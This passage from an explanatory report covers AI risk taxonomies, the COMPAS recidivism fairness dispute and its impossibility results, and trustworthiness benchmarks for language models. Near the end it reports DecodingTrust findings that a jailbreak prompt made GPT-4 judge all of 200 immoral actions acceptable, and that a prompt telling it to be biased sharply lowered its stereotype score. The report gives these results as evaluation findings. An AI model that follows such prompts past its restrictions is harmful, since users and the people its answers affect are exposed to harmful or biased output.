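The bank's table has six rows because six dimensions recur across official lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository, the database introduced at the start, is the most systematic attempt to find out whether six dimensions cover the risks. Slattery and colleagues gathered 17,288 records from an April 2024 search of research databases, from citations and from expert suggestions. Two people screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their choices and ranked the remaining records by likely relevance. They stopped after 7,945, when the rest seemed unlikely to be useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations from experts and the public added 31 more.

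Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks by starting from existing classifications and revising the categories until the risks fitted. This produced the 24 areas. The average framework covers a third of them, the narrowest covers one and the broadest covers 20. More than three quarters of the documents discuss failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7 per cent discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent discuss the welfare of AI systems.

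A team that combines several lists can still miss many areas. If each list covered eight of the 24 areas at random, three lists together would miss about seven. Real lists concentrate on the same popular areas, so three average lists would probably miss more.

The gaps may matter less for a particular system than these figures suggest. The loan model doesn't interact with other AI systems, and a list that leaves out AI welfare does the bank no harm. Finer divisions within familiar subjects matter more. Slattery and colleagues separate unfair discrimination from unequal performance across groups, and the 400 loans are a clear case of unequal performance. A team whose list contained only "discrimination" might check whether the model uses gender or ethnicity, find that it doesn't, and stop without comparing its performance across groups.

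The repository also has gaps. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents in languages other than English and lists for a single sector, such as lending, and they advise users with a narrow field to consult specialist lists as well. One person assigned each risk to a category, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would assign the risks the same way. The database has no estimates of likelihood or severity. It is still growing, and the December 2025 revision alone added nine frameworks and about 200 categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

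### Where the frameworks agree

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the AI auditing firm Eticas, compared frameworks more closely, but from their firm's point of view. Their taxonomy has 70 detailed risks in ten categories. They looked for matches between the eight categories they have published and 18 outside frameworks, including the AI Act, NIST's framework, the OECD principles and China's framework.

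| Eticas category | Frameworks with a close match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Reliability | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Governance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

Agreement on the first few categories is stronger than it looks, because some of the 18 frameworks cover only one subject. Of the five with no match for bias and fairness, three are technical standards on other topics and two are lists of risks from agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with tools. Agents themselves have few close matches. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this to the binding rules being complete before, or just as, agents came into wide use. Methods for listing the risks of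 agents have developed separately.

The comparison depends heavily on who makes it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found no match between the Chinese framework and either reliability or transparency and explainability, although the Chinese list of flaws has included weak robustness and poor explainability since its first version. They matched that framework only by broad category, because it sorts risks by source and theirs does not. They describe the results as tentative, and their reviewers made the matches by hand.

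A comparison that starts from a firm's own categories can't reveal risks the firm left out, so the firm also checked its taxonomy for each of the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile. The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly, but not intellectual property. The firm acknowledged that gap and left it, because an audit of a system cannot settle copyright questions. This is a fairer test, but it can only find missing risks that are on NIST's list.

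### What users complain about

Another way to test a list is to collect problems that people have had and see where they fit in it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, did this with Reddit discussions about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They gathered posts from 51 forums between November 2022 and June 2025. After removing duplicates, irrelevant posts and very short comments, they had 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then picked out 32,302 problems that users described and assigned each to one of NIST's seven characteristics.

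| NIST characteristic | Share of reported problems |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.39% |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.35% |
| Secure and resilient | 9.27% |
| Safe | 6.39% |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | 4.52% |
| Privacy-enhanced | 3.85% |
| Explainable and interpretable | 1.23% |

To check the sorting, Li and colleagues coded 200 entries by hand, and the language model assigned the same characteristic in 87 per cent of cases. That is enough agreement to establish that reliability is by far the most common characteristic, but the shares of the small categories are less certain. If the model was wrong 13 per cent of the time throughout, it misplaced about 4,200 problems, while explainability and interpretability together contain only about 400. Their true share could be several times larger or smaller.

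These figures measure how often people complain, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. A user can see that a chatbot has invented a court case, but someone has to compare many conversations to see that it gives women worse career advice than it gives men. Li and colleagues similarly say that problems with fairness and transparency may be less obvious in daily use. A low share of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a dimension matters little. The bank could receive hundreds of complaints about its slow website and none about the 400 loans, because no applicant can see how the model treats anyone else.

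The study also cannot show whether NIST's list is complete, because the language model had to assign every problem to one of the seven characteristics, even when the fit was bad. It put one user's complaint that the Gemini app had no convenient phone icon under "accountable and transparent", and another's that classmates who cheated with chatbots got the same grades for no work under fairness. Many of the complaints about Claude under "secure and resilient" concerned an unstable service, but a reader who saw only the heading might wrongly think they were about hacking. A "none of these" option would have made the study a much better test of the list.

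### Whether a list helps people find more

A list's completeness and its usefulness need separate evidence. All 1,725 entries in the MIT database would overwhelm a small bank, but a card with the single question "Who is missing from the training data?" might be enough for the bank to find its worst problem.

Most of the evidence concerns whether the lists are complete. Steimers and Schneider compared their list of risk sources with published quality measures and official requirements, and it seemed complete. They then tested it on fatal accidents, including crashes of automated vehicles, reasoning that an assessment using the list should have caught the technical faults that investigators later found. Some of the accidents involved weak hardware, which was not on the list, so they added it. The earlier comparisons had not revealed this gap, presumably because the other lists had it too. Even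 so, the test was easier than assessing a system before an accident, because a fault is easier to match to a heading once an investigator has explained it.

There is much less evidence that a list makes assessors find more threats. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 areas as a checklist for design reviews, but they have not measured what reviewers find with it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues draw on audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, which suggests that auditors can work with such a list. Li and colleagues sorted problems that users had already found. None of the three works compares people who had a list with people who did not.

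A simple experiment could test whether a list helps assessors find threats. Researchers could plant ten faults in a loan model, six that appear on the usual lists and four that don't, and give the model to 40 assessors, half of them with a checklist. If the checklist group found more of the six listed faults than the other group and as many of the other four, the list would have helped. If it found more of the six but fewer of the four, the list would have led assessors to focus on listed faults at the expense of others, and its value would depend on which faults do the most damage.

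### Box-ticking and the case for a shared checklist

That narrowing is part of the objection that lists encourage box-ticking, since a team that has filled in every row may feel it has finished. The objection is also that a tick can stand for very little work. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that naming a risk is easy compared with turning it into a test, a measured value and a judgement of severity, and that almost all taxonomies only name risks. Eticas sells that further work, so it has an interest in the argument, but its worked example is persuasive.

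The example uses published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from earlier in a conversation. The model revealed none when the conversation contained no example of such a disclosure. It revealed the address in 51 per cent of trials after one example and in 84 per cent after three. A team that ran only the first test could honestly tick "privacy" on its checklist. Reporting the average of all three tests, 45 per cent, would hide both the apparent safety of the first result and the severity of the last. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a system by its worst result, which here gives an E, the lowest grade. The thresholds behind that grade are a first attempt, and the firm keeps most of its other thresholds private, so outsiders can't check whether it grades consistently.

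One reason to use a shared checklist is that even experts easily forget things. Steimers and Schneider specialise in machine safety, yet they left out hardware until accident reports reminded them of it. They also observe that small and medium-sized companies without experience in this area will need a lot of help for a long time. Such a company is unlikely to come up with a good list on its own.

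Specialists also tend to overlook risks outside their own field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which has concentrated on injustice and present harm, and AI safety, which has concentrated on anticipating risks from more capable systems. They used a language model to classify the papers, and it classed 95.4 per cent as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. A list from one field alone is likely to reflect that field's priorities, as is an assessment by a team trained in it. A checklist that draws on both fields at least shows the team concerns it would not have raised itself.

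Using the same list also makes assessments comparable. If 50 banks answer the same questions, a regulator can see that 47 tested their models on self-employed applicants and three did not. If each bank chose its own questions, those three could leave that question out, and the regulator might not notice. This is a considerable advantage even if the list is incomplete.

Box-ticking is mainly a fault in how people fill in a checklist, so a bank can guard against much of it without giving up the common rows. Its team could write down every threat it can think of before opening the list, which would reduce the narrowing effect. For each row, the bank could require a test, a result, and a limit that it set before seeing the result. Rows without a test should stay visibly empty. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do this with leaks of private data between customers of a shared system, which they list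 although they have no test for them yet.

The team also has to keep adding rows. If the complaints desk discovers that the online form rejects surnames with an apostrophe, the bank should add a row for the fault and tell whoever maintains the shared list, since other banks may have bought the same form.

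## The COMPAS risk score: fairness against fairness

The bank in the earlier table of possible failures tested fairness by comparing refusals among applicants who would have repaid, but it could have chosen a different comparison. The best-known dispute over which comparison to use concerns criminal defendants assessed by COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it in 1998. By 2018 it had assessed more than a million people, according to *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dartmouth's account of its own researchers' work.

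COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10 using a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low" risk, 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Judges in Broward County, Florida, mainly use the score to decide whom to release before trial, and judges in Wisconsin may also consider it at sentencing.

### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

In *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending,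 excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations.

ProPublica calculated error rates for 7,214 people, treating a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants. The last two rows are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share flagged (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
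| Of those rearrested, share not flagged (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those flagged, share rearrested (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Of everyone, share flagged | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| Of everyone, share predicted correctly | 2,359 of 3,696 (64%) | 1,644 of 2,454 (67%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe based its defence on the third row, because flagged defendants in both groups were rearrested at nearly the same rate.

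Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls Northpointe's measure "predictive parity" and ProPublica's measure "error rate balance". A third measure, calibration, requires each score, such as a 7, to correspond to the same risk in every group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and satisfied predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used. Statistical parity, in the fourth row, requires a tool to flag an equal share of each group. Chouldechova considers that hard to justify for predictions of crime, though it may suit hiring or admissions. Legal scholars use more measures, and Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* distinguishes at least seven that compare a tool's outputs across groups.

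Northpointe's defence is weaker for sex than for race. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are mathematically connected. The connection involves four quantities:

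- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

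FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. The tool has a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent for both groups.

In the first group, 50 people reoffend and the tool flags 30 of them. Those 30 must make up 60 per cent of all flags, so the tool flags 50 people in total, 20 of them wrongly. The other 50 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent.

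In the second group, 30 people reoffend and 70 do not. The tool flags 30 people, 18 who reoffend and 12 who do not, so it wrongly flags about 17 per cent of the 70 who do not reoffend.

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend (equal positive predictive value, or PPV), but its false positive rates are far apart. The difference in base rates alone causes this gap. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested, so any tool with equal PPVs would have had unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

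Chouldechova describes three ways to adjust a tool, each giving up one equality to keep the other two. Under the first option, the tool in the example could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 per cent and keep its PPV at 60 per cent, but the group's false negative rate would rise to 74 per cent, so the tool would find only about 13 of the 50 reoffenders. A similar change to COMPAS would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 per cent to around 70 per cent. The second option equalises false negative rates and leaves false positive rates unequal, as in the example.

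Chouldechova thinks giving up equal PPVs, the third option, may be preferable in some cases. But equal error rates are not always an improvement. If the tool wrongly flagged 16 more people in the second group, both groups would have false positive and false negative rates of 40 per cent. Nobody in the first group would be better off, and a flag in the second group would be correct only 39 per cent of the time.

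### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's formula applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 70 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend must also be the same in both groups.

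They proved that no method can meet all three conditions unless prediction is perfect, meaning everyone's outcome is certain from the data, or base rates are equal across groups.

The reason is that in a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose reoffenders average 0.7 in both of the groups above. The first group's overall average must be 0.5, so its non-reoffenders must average 0.3. The second group's overall average must be 0.3, so its non-reoffenders must average about 0.13. When base rates differ, the groups' averages can match for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders only if every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

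The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing COMPAS with a judge who estimates probabilities would not remove the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers studying educational and employment tests had already shown by the 1970s that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

### Choosing a measure by the harm

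One reply is to choose the measure that best tracks the harm at stake. If judges detain people with high scores, a false positive is someone jailed who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a simple policy that gives everyone flagged a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not.

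If a high score instead brings help, such as drug treatment or housing, the people who lose out are those the tool fails to flag, so the false negative rate matters more. The federal courts use another score partly to direct such help. The right measure for the same tool can therefore differ between a jail and a treatment programme.

Calibration still matters in both places. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their race.

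Each measure can also miss unfair treatment. Suppose a tool gave everyone in the first group a score of 0.5 and everyone in the second 0.3, and these scores matched the groups' actual reoffending rates. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, even though the tool had judged people only by their group. With a cut-off at 0.4, it would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

False positive rates can mislead in a different way because they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the police start arresting more people in the first group for trivial offences, which adds 50 people who all get low scores and never reoffend. The tool still wrongly flags the same 20 people, but they are now 20 out of 100 non-reoffenders instead of 20 out of 50, so the false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent and the tool looks much fairer.

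### Questioning the data and the use

Another reply is that the base rates may be wrong. Courts want to predict crime, but the data record arrests. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, so many offenders never appear in the data.

Uneven policing could produce the whole conflict in the worked example. Suppose half the people in each group commit another crime, and the police catch every offender in the first group but only 60 per cent in the second. The recorded base rates would then be 50 and 30 per cent, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score calibrated to arrests would understate the second group's risk of committing a crime. Nobody has shown that policing explains the gap in Broward County, but calibration against arrest records can't rule it out.

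ProPublica's dataset also has faults. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found that 3.75 per cent of the matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important error in how the reporters had built the two-year data, which many researchers have reused to test definitions of fairness. However, the general pattern does not depend on this dataset. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) tested a different risk tool on data from defendants in New York City. The tool's overall accuracy was similar across racial and ethnic groups, but it misclassified Black defendants as high-risk more often than Hispanic or white defendants.

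A court can also reduce the harm without changing the score. Under Chouldechova's simple policy, halving the extra sentence for flagged defendants halves the racial difference in average sentences. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use the score, in a case brought by a defendant named Loomis. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), judges may not use risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. These limits give the score a much smaller role, though it is hard to tell from a judge's written reasons how much it influenced the decision.

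### How much approximate fairness is possible

Both impossibility results concern exact equality, and a court might accept small gaps. This helps most when the groups' base rates are close. If the base rates in the worked example were 32 and 30 per cent, with the same PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rates would be about 19 and 17 per cent, a gap few people would protest.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on another team's study of 18 real-world datasets. When that team allowed small disparities, it found many models that nearly satisfied several conflicting fairness measures at once. It concluded that the impossibility results often overstate the practical trade-offs. Similarly, Chouldechova's analysis of COMPAS found that allowing even a small difference in positive predictive value (PPV) greatly widened the range of possible error rates.

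Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. This is consistent with the study of 18 datasets if "nearly" is defined loosely enough. A gap of five percentage points might be acceptable in advertising but not in pretrial detention.

The size of a gap between groups also depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further impossibility results, uses the ratio of the groups' risks. Error rates of 2 and 1 per cent differ by one point, as do rates of 41 and 40 per cent, but in the first case one group faces twice the risk of the other. COMPAS has a large gap by either measure, with false positive rates that differ by 21 points and a ratio of about 1.9.

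*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to the rule used to judge them, its designer can influence how they behave as well as which errors the rule makes. The paper constructs rules that achieve both predictive parity and equal error rates, even for groups that differ substantially. By Chouldechova's formula, an imperfect but useful tool can do this only if the groups' base rates end up equal. That is conceivable in lending, where borrowers may take more care to repay if a good record earns them a cheaper loan. It is less plausible for COMPAS, because defendants can't respond to the details of a formula they have never seen.

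Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, because a model that passes every check on the list will still fail some other one. For example, two groups of loan applicants might have the same average debt, while one has many more people with very large debts. A check on averages would miss this difference, but a check on debts above $50,000 would find it. Each well-chosen check reduces the largest difference that could remain, but no finite number of checks removes it.

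This is a strict idea of fairness, since some differences between groups are harmless and no court needs to eliminate them. The theorem rules out the claim that a model is fair because it passed five tests. Matsui Smola and Smola also showed that a developer can achieve approximate fairness by removing only part of the information about group membership from a model's inputs. The further apart the groups' base rates are, the more fairness the developer has to give up to keep the same predictive power.

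The older results also apply to a language model that does the same job as COMPAS. If a court uses one to estimate each defendant's probability of reoffending, or a website uses one to flag abusive posts by speakers of two dialects, unequal base rates create the same conflict. The results don't apply to much of what language models write. For example, no later outcome can show that a reference letter was a false positive, so testing whether a model writes warmer letters for men than for women requires a different measure.

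### A formula that outsiders could not check

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the debate over fairness measures distracted people from transparency, a more important and more attainable goal. Northpointe told ProPublica which kinds of factors its formula included, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

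Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula from the Broward data. According to the documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which each additional year of age lowers the risk by the same amount. They looked for the lowest score at each age, mostly among people with no criminal history, for whom little except age should affect the result. These minimum scores should lie on a straight line, but their decline slowed with age. The raw scores, before conversion to the scale of 1 to 10, fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

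ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues argue that this adjustment fails if it treats age wrongly. After removing their own estimate of age's effect on the score, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They say ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, but its published model sorted people into three wide age bands, which could also miss much of the effect. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the company can confirm their reconstruction of COMPAS.

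They also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A model can therefore produce the disputed gap without data on race, for instance if one group of defendants is younger on average.

Because the COMPAS calculation is secret, even the number of inputs is disputed. Rudin and colleagues, like the Dartmouth researchers, describe COMPAS as using 137 variables, and they worry that with so many, a typing error could go unnoticed. They found people with long criminal histories and surprisingly low scores, but could not tell whether these were mistakes. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs. Part of the disagreement may be about counting, because the documentation describes subscales that each combine several answers. Under either count, a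 defendant who suspects an error can't repeat the calculation to check it.

The usual defence of secrecy is that companies would not invest in such tools if competitors could copy them. Rudin and colleagues reply that academics already produce and publish equally accurate models. Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity. The court rejected the argument but required reports to judges to include written warnings about the score's limitations. These general warnings about COMPAS do not help a defendant find a mistake in an individual score.

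### Three rules that match its accuracy

Secrecy would be easier to defend if it bought better predictions. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested this with a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules. The program can prove that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better on the training data, after a penalty for length. For ProPublica's data it found a list that predicts a new arrest within two years for:

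1. men aged 18 to 20;
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
3. anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. Angelino and colleagues tested such lists on data held back from the search and found them 66.5 per cent accurate, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. Interpretability did not reduce accuracy here, unlike in the invented lending example.

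It also didn't improve fairness, because the rules had racial gaps in their errors similar to those of COMPAS. But it is easier to argue about whether rules are fair when people can read them. Anyone can see that the first rule flags a 19-year-old man with no criminal record but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and a legislature could debate whether that is acceptable. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on the rules, which don't account for how harmful each kind of error is and don't identify what causes crime.

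### COMPAS against untrained people

Reliability requires a stated level of performance, and courts never set one for COMPAS. Its accuracy in ProPublica's data was about 65 per cent, while a tool that predicted that nobody would be arrested again would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid at Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with a more demanding baseline, the judgement of people with no expertise in criminal justice.

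Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from a set of 1,000, giving details such as age, sex and criminal history. On average, individual participants predicted reoffending correctly 62 per cent of the time. Pooling the answers for each defendant raised accuracy to 67 per cent, which was not significantly different from the 65.2 per cent for COMPAS. The participants' predictions also had significant racial disparities. A simple model with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS or the pooled answers.

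The company objected that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested the two-input model on the same data, which would inflate its accuracy. It also argued that matching a pooled crowd was a good result, since combining many judgements is known to improve predictions. These points are a reasonable defence of the score's accuracy, but they don't give a court a reason to pay for a secret formula when a model using two public facts predicts as well.

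Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people, because participants saw only a few highly relevant facts and learned after every answer whether they were right. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four datasets, varying the feedback, the amount of information and the base rate. Under the original conditions, they got nearly the same result as the first experiment, with 64 per cent accuracy for people and 65 per cent for COMPAS.

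People did worse in the other three datasets. For violent crime, where only 11 per cent of defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People reached 83 per cent with feedback and 60 per cent without it, because they greatly overestimated the risk. But predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been just as accurate as COMPAS.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and tools could rank defendants by risk. In a dataset with detailed case descriptions and a 9 per cent reoffending rate, the half of defendants whom participants ranked as riskiest included 58 per cent of those who reoffended, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74 per cent when ranked by LSI-R, another commercial tool, and 80 per cent when ranked by a statistical model that Lin and colleagues built.

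Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings. The tools did best in conditions closer to those in a courtroom, where a judge has a long file and may never learn what a released defendant went on to do. But neither experiment tested judges, so the evidence doesn't show whether COMPAS improves on the decisions judges would make without it.

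## Benchmarks that score language models on each dimension

Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They could judge COMPAS by one outcome, whether a defendant was arrested again, but no single outcome is enough for a language model, which writes letters, answers medical questions and produces code.

Whoever scores a model on a dimension has to choose the tasks, define a failure and decide how to average the results. Suppose the bank wants a safety score for its new chatbot. It could write 500 requests for help with fraud, count an answer as a failure if a fraudster could use it, and report the percentage of requests without a failure. The score would change if the bank added requests about self-harm, or if it counted only detailed instructions as failures.

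A model's score can also depend on how its answers are judged. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes four methods: comparing the answer with a reference answer, reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, having a second model judge the text, and running any code the model wrote. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may assign the highest probability to option B but choose option C in its written answer.

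### Fairness from definition to score

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with six small open models, on eight dimensions that they call perspectives. One of these is fairness. Their definition is the statistical parity of the COMPAS dispute, under which a model should make the favourable prediction equally often for each group. They measure the gap:

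Gap = |P(model predicts high income, given a man) − P(model predicts high income, given a woman)|

The test items come from Adult, a dataset that lists 14 facts about each person and whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Wang and colleagues turned each record into text. One record describes a 19-year-old white woman who finished high school, has never married and works 24 hours a week. The model has to predict whether she earned more than $50,000. Each test set contains 200 people.

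GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked to predict who had a high income, on a test set in which men and women were equally likely to have one. The shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes differed by 0.21 for GPT-4 and 0.17 for GPT-3.5. A model would have a gap of 0.21 if, for example, it predicted a high income for 40 of 100 men and 19 of 100 women. The test set was so small that chance alone could move either model's gap by about 0.1, so the test doesn't establish which model was fairer.

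For the final score, Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps from three kinds of test, subtracted the average from 1 and multiplied by 100. The tests differed in whether the prompt included worked examples, and in whether those examples were balanced between the sexes. GPT-4 scored 63.67 and GPT-3.5 scored 77.57, while four of the small open models scored a perfect 100. (The three parts published for GPT-4 average 60.4, which doesn't match its total.)

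The small models were probably not the fairest. The easiest way to avoid a gap is to give everyone the same answer, so a model that predicted a low income for all 200 people would score 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a higher fairness score also indicates a weaker ability to predict.

The score also penalises accuracy. In some test sets, men are much more likely than women to have high incomes. If the difference is 50 percentage points, a model that classifies every person correctly has a gap of 0.5. Such a model would score only about 67 overall, assuming the test sets within each part count equally. GPT-4's low total is therefore weak evidence of prejudice. Its gap of 0.21 on the balanced test set is better evidence, because a perfect model would have no gap there.

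The score omits much of the original idea of fairness. The working definition at the start of this report prohibits unjustifiable differences, but the score counts every difference, whatever the reason. Wang and colleagues also measured gaps in error rates, a measure closer to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS, but left them out of the total. The test involves predicting incomes, not handling applications, so a model could make even predictions and still write colder letters to women whose loans the bank refuses.

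### Two early scorecards

*DecodingTrust* used about 536,000 prompts to test each GPT model, and testing GPT-4 cost about $9,000. The table gives the scores for both GPT models and for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Perspective | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.00 | 41.00 | 80.00 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.00 | 77.00 | 97.60 |
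| Robustness to adversarial text | 56.69 | 64.04 | 51.01 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 73.58 | 87.55 | 75.65 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 81.28 | 77.94 | 55.54 |
| Privacy | 70.13 | 66.11 | 97.39 |
| Machine ethics | 86.38 | 76.60 | 40.58 |
| Fairness | 77.57 | 63.67 | 100.00 |

GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was easier to manipulate with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely, including harmful ones. In one test, the models had to recognise 200 immoral actions. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 judged 4 per cent of them acceptable and GPT-3.5 judged 6 per cent acceptable. One jailbreak raised these figures to 100 per cent for GPT-4 and 20 per cent for GPT-3.5.

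The averages in the table hide this kind of weakness. GPT-4's 77 for stereotype bias averages 99 with an ordinary prompt, 93 with a prompt that loosened its content rules, and 40 with a prompt that also told it to be biased. A bank whose staff are the only users might care mostly about the 99, but some users of a public chatbot will try the third kind of prompt.

*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. It lists eight dimensions of trustworthiness, based on a review of 600 papers: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Proprietary models generally did better than open ones, although Llama 2 beat them on many tasks. GPT-4 was the best model at recognising stereotypes, but was right only 65 per cent of the time.

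TrustLLM's *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* also uses the Adult data for one of its fairness tests, but its score measures something different. According to the project's website, the score is a p-value, and higher is better. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large by chance if the model treated the groups alike. It depends on how many people are in the test, so a biased model can look fairer because the test is smaller.

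Huang and colleagues scored only six of their eight dimensions, "due to the difficulty of benchmarking transparency and accountability". A benchmark scores a model's replies to prompts, but those replies can't show whether the developer has documented its training data or who is responsible for a mistake. Researchers could instead score transparency by reading a company's documents.

Leaving out transparency probably affected the ranking. A company that disclosed nothing about its model lost no points, so a transparency score might well have reduced the closed models' lead. Neither project lists explainability or interpretability. Of the six dimensions in this report, *TrustLLM* scores safety and fairness under those names and covers parts of reliability under truthfulness and robustness.

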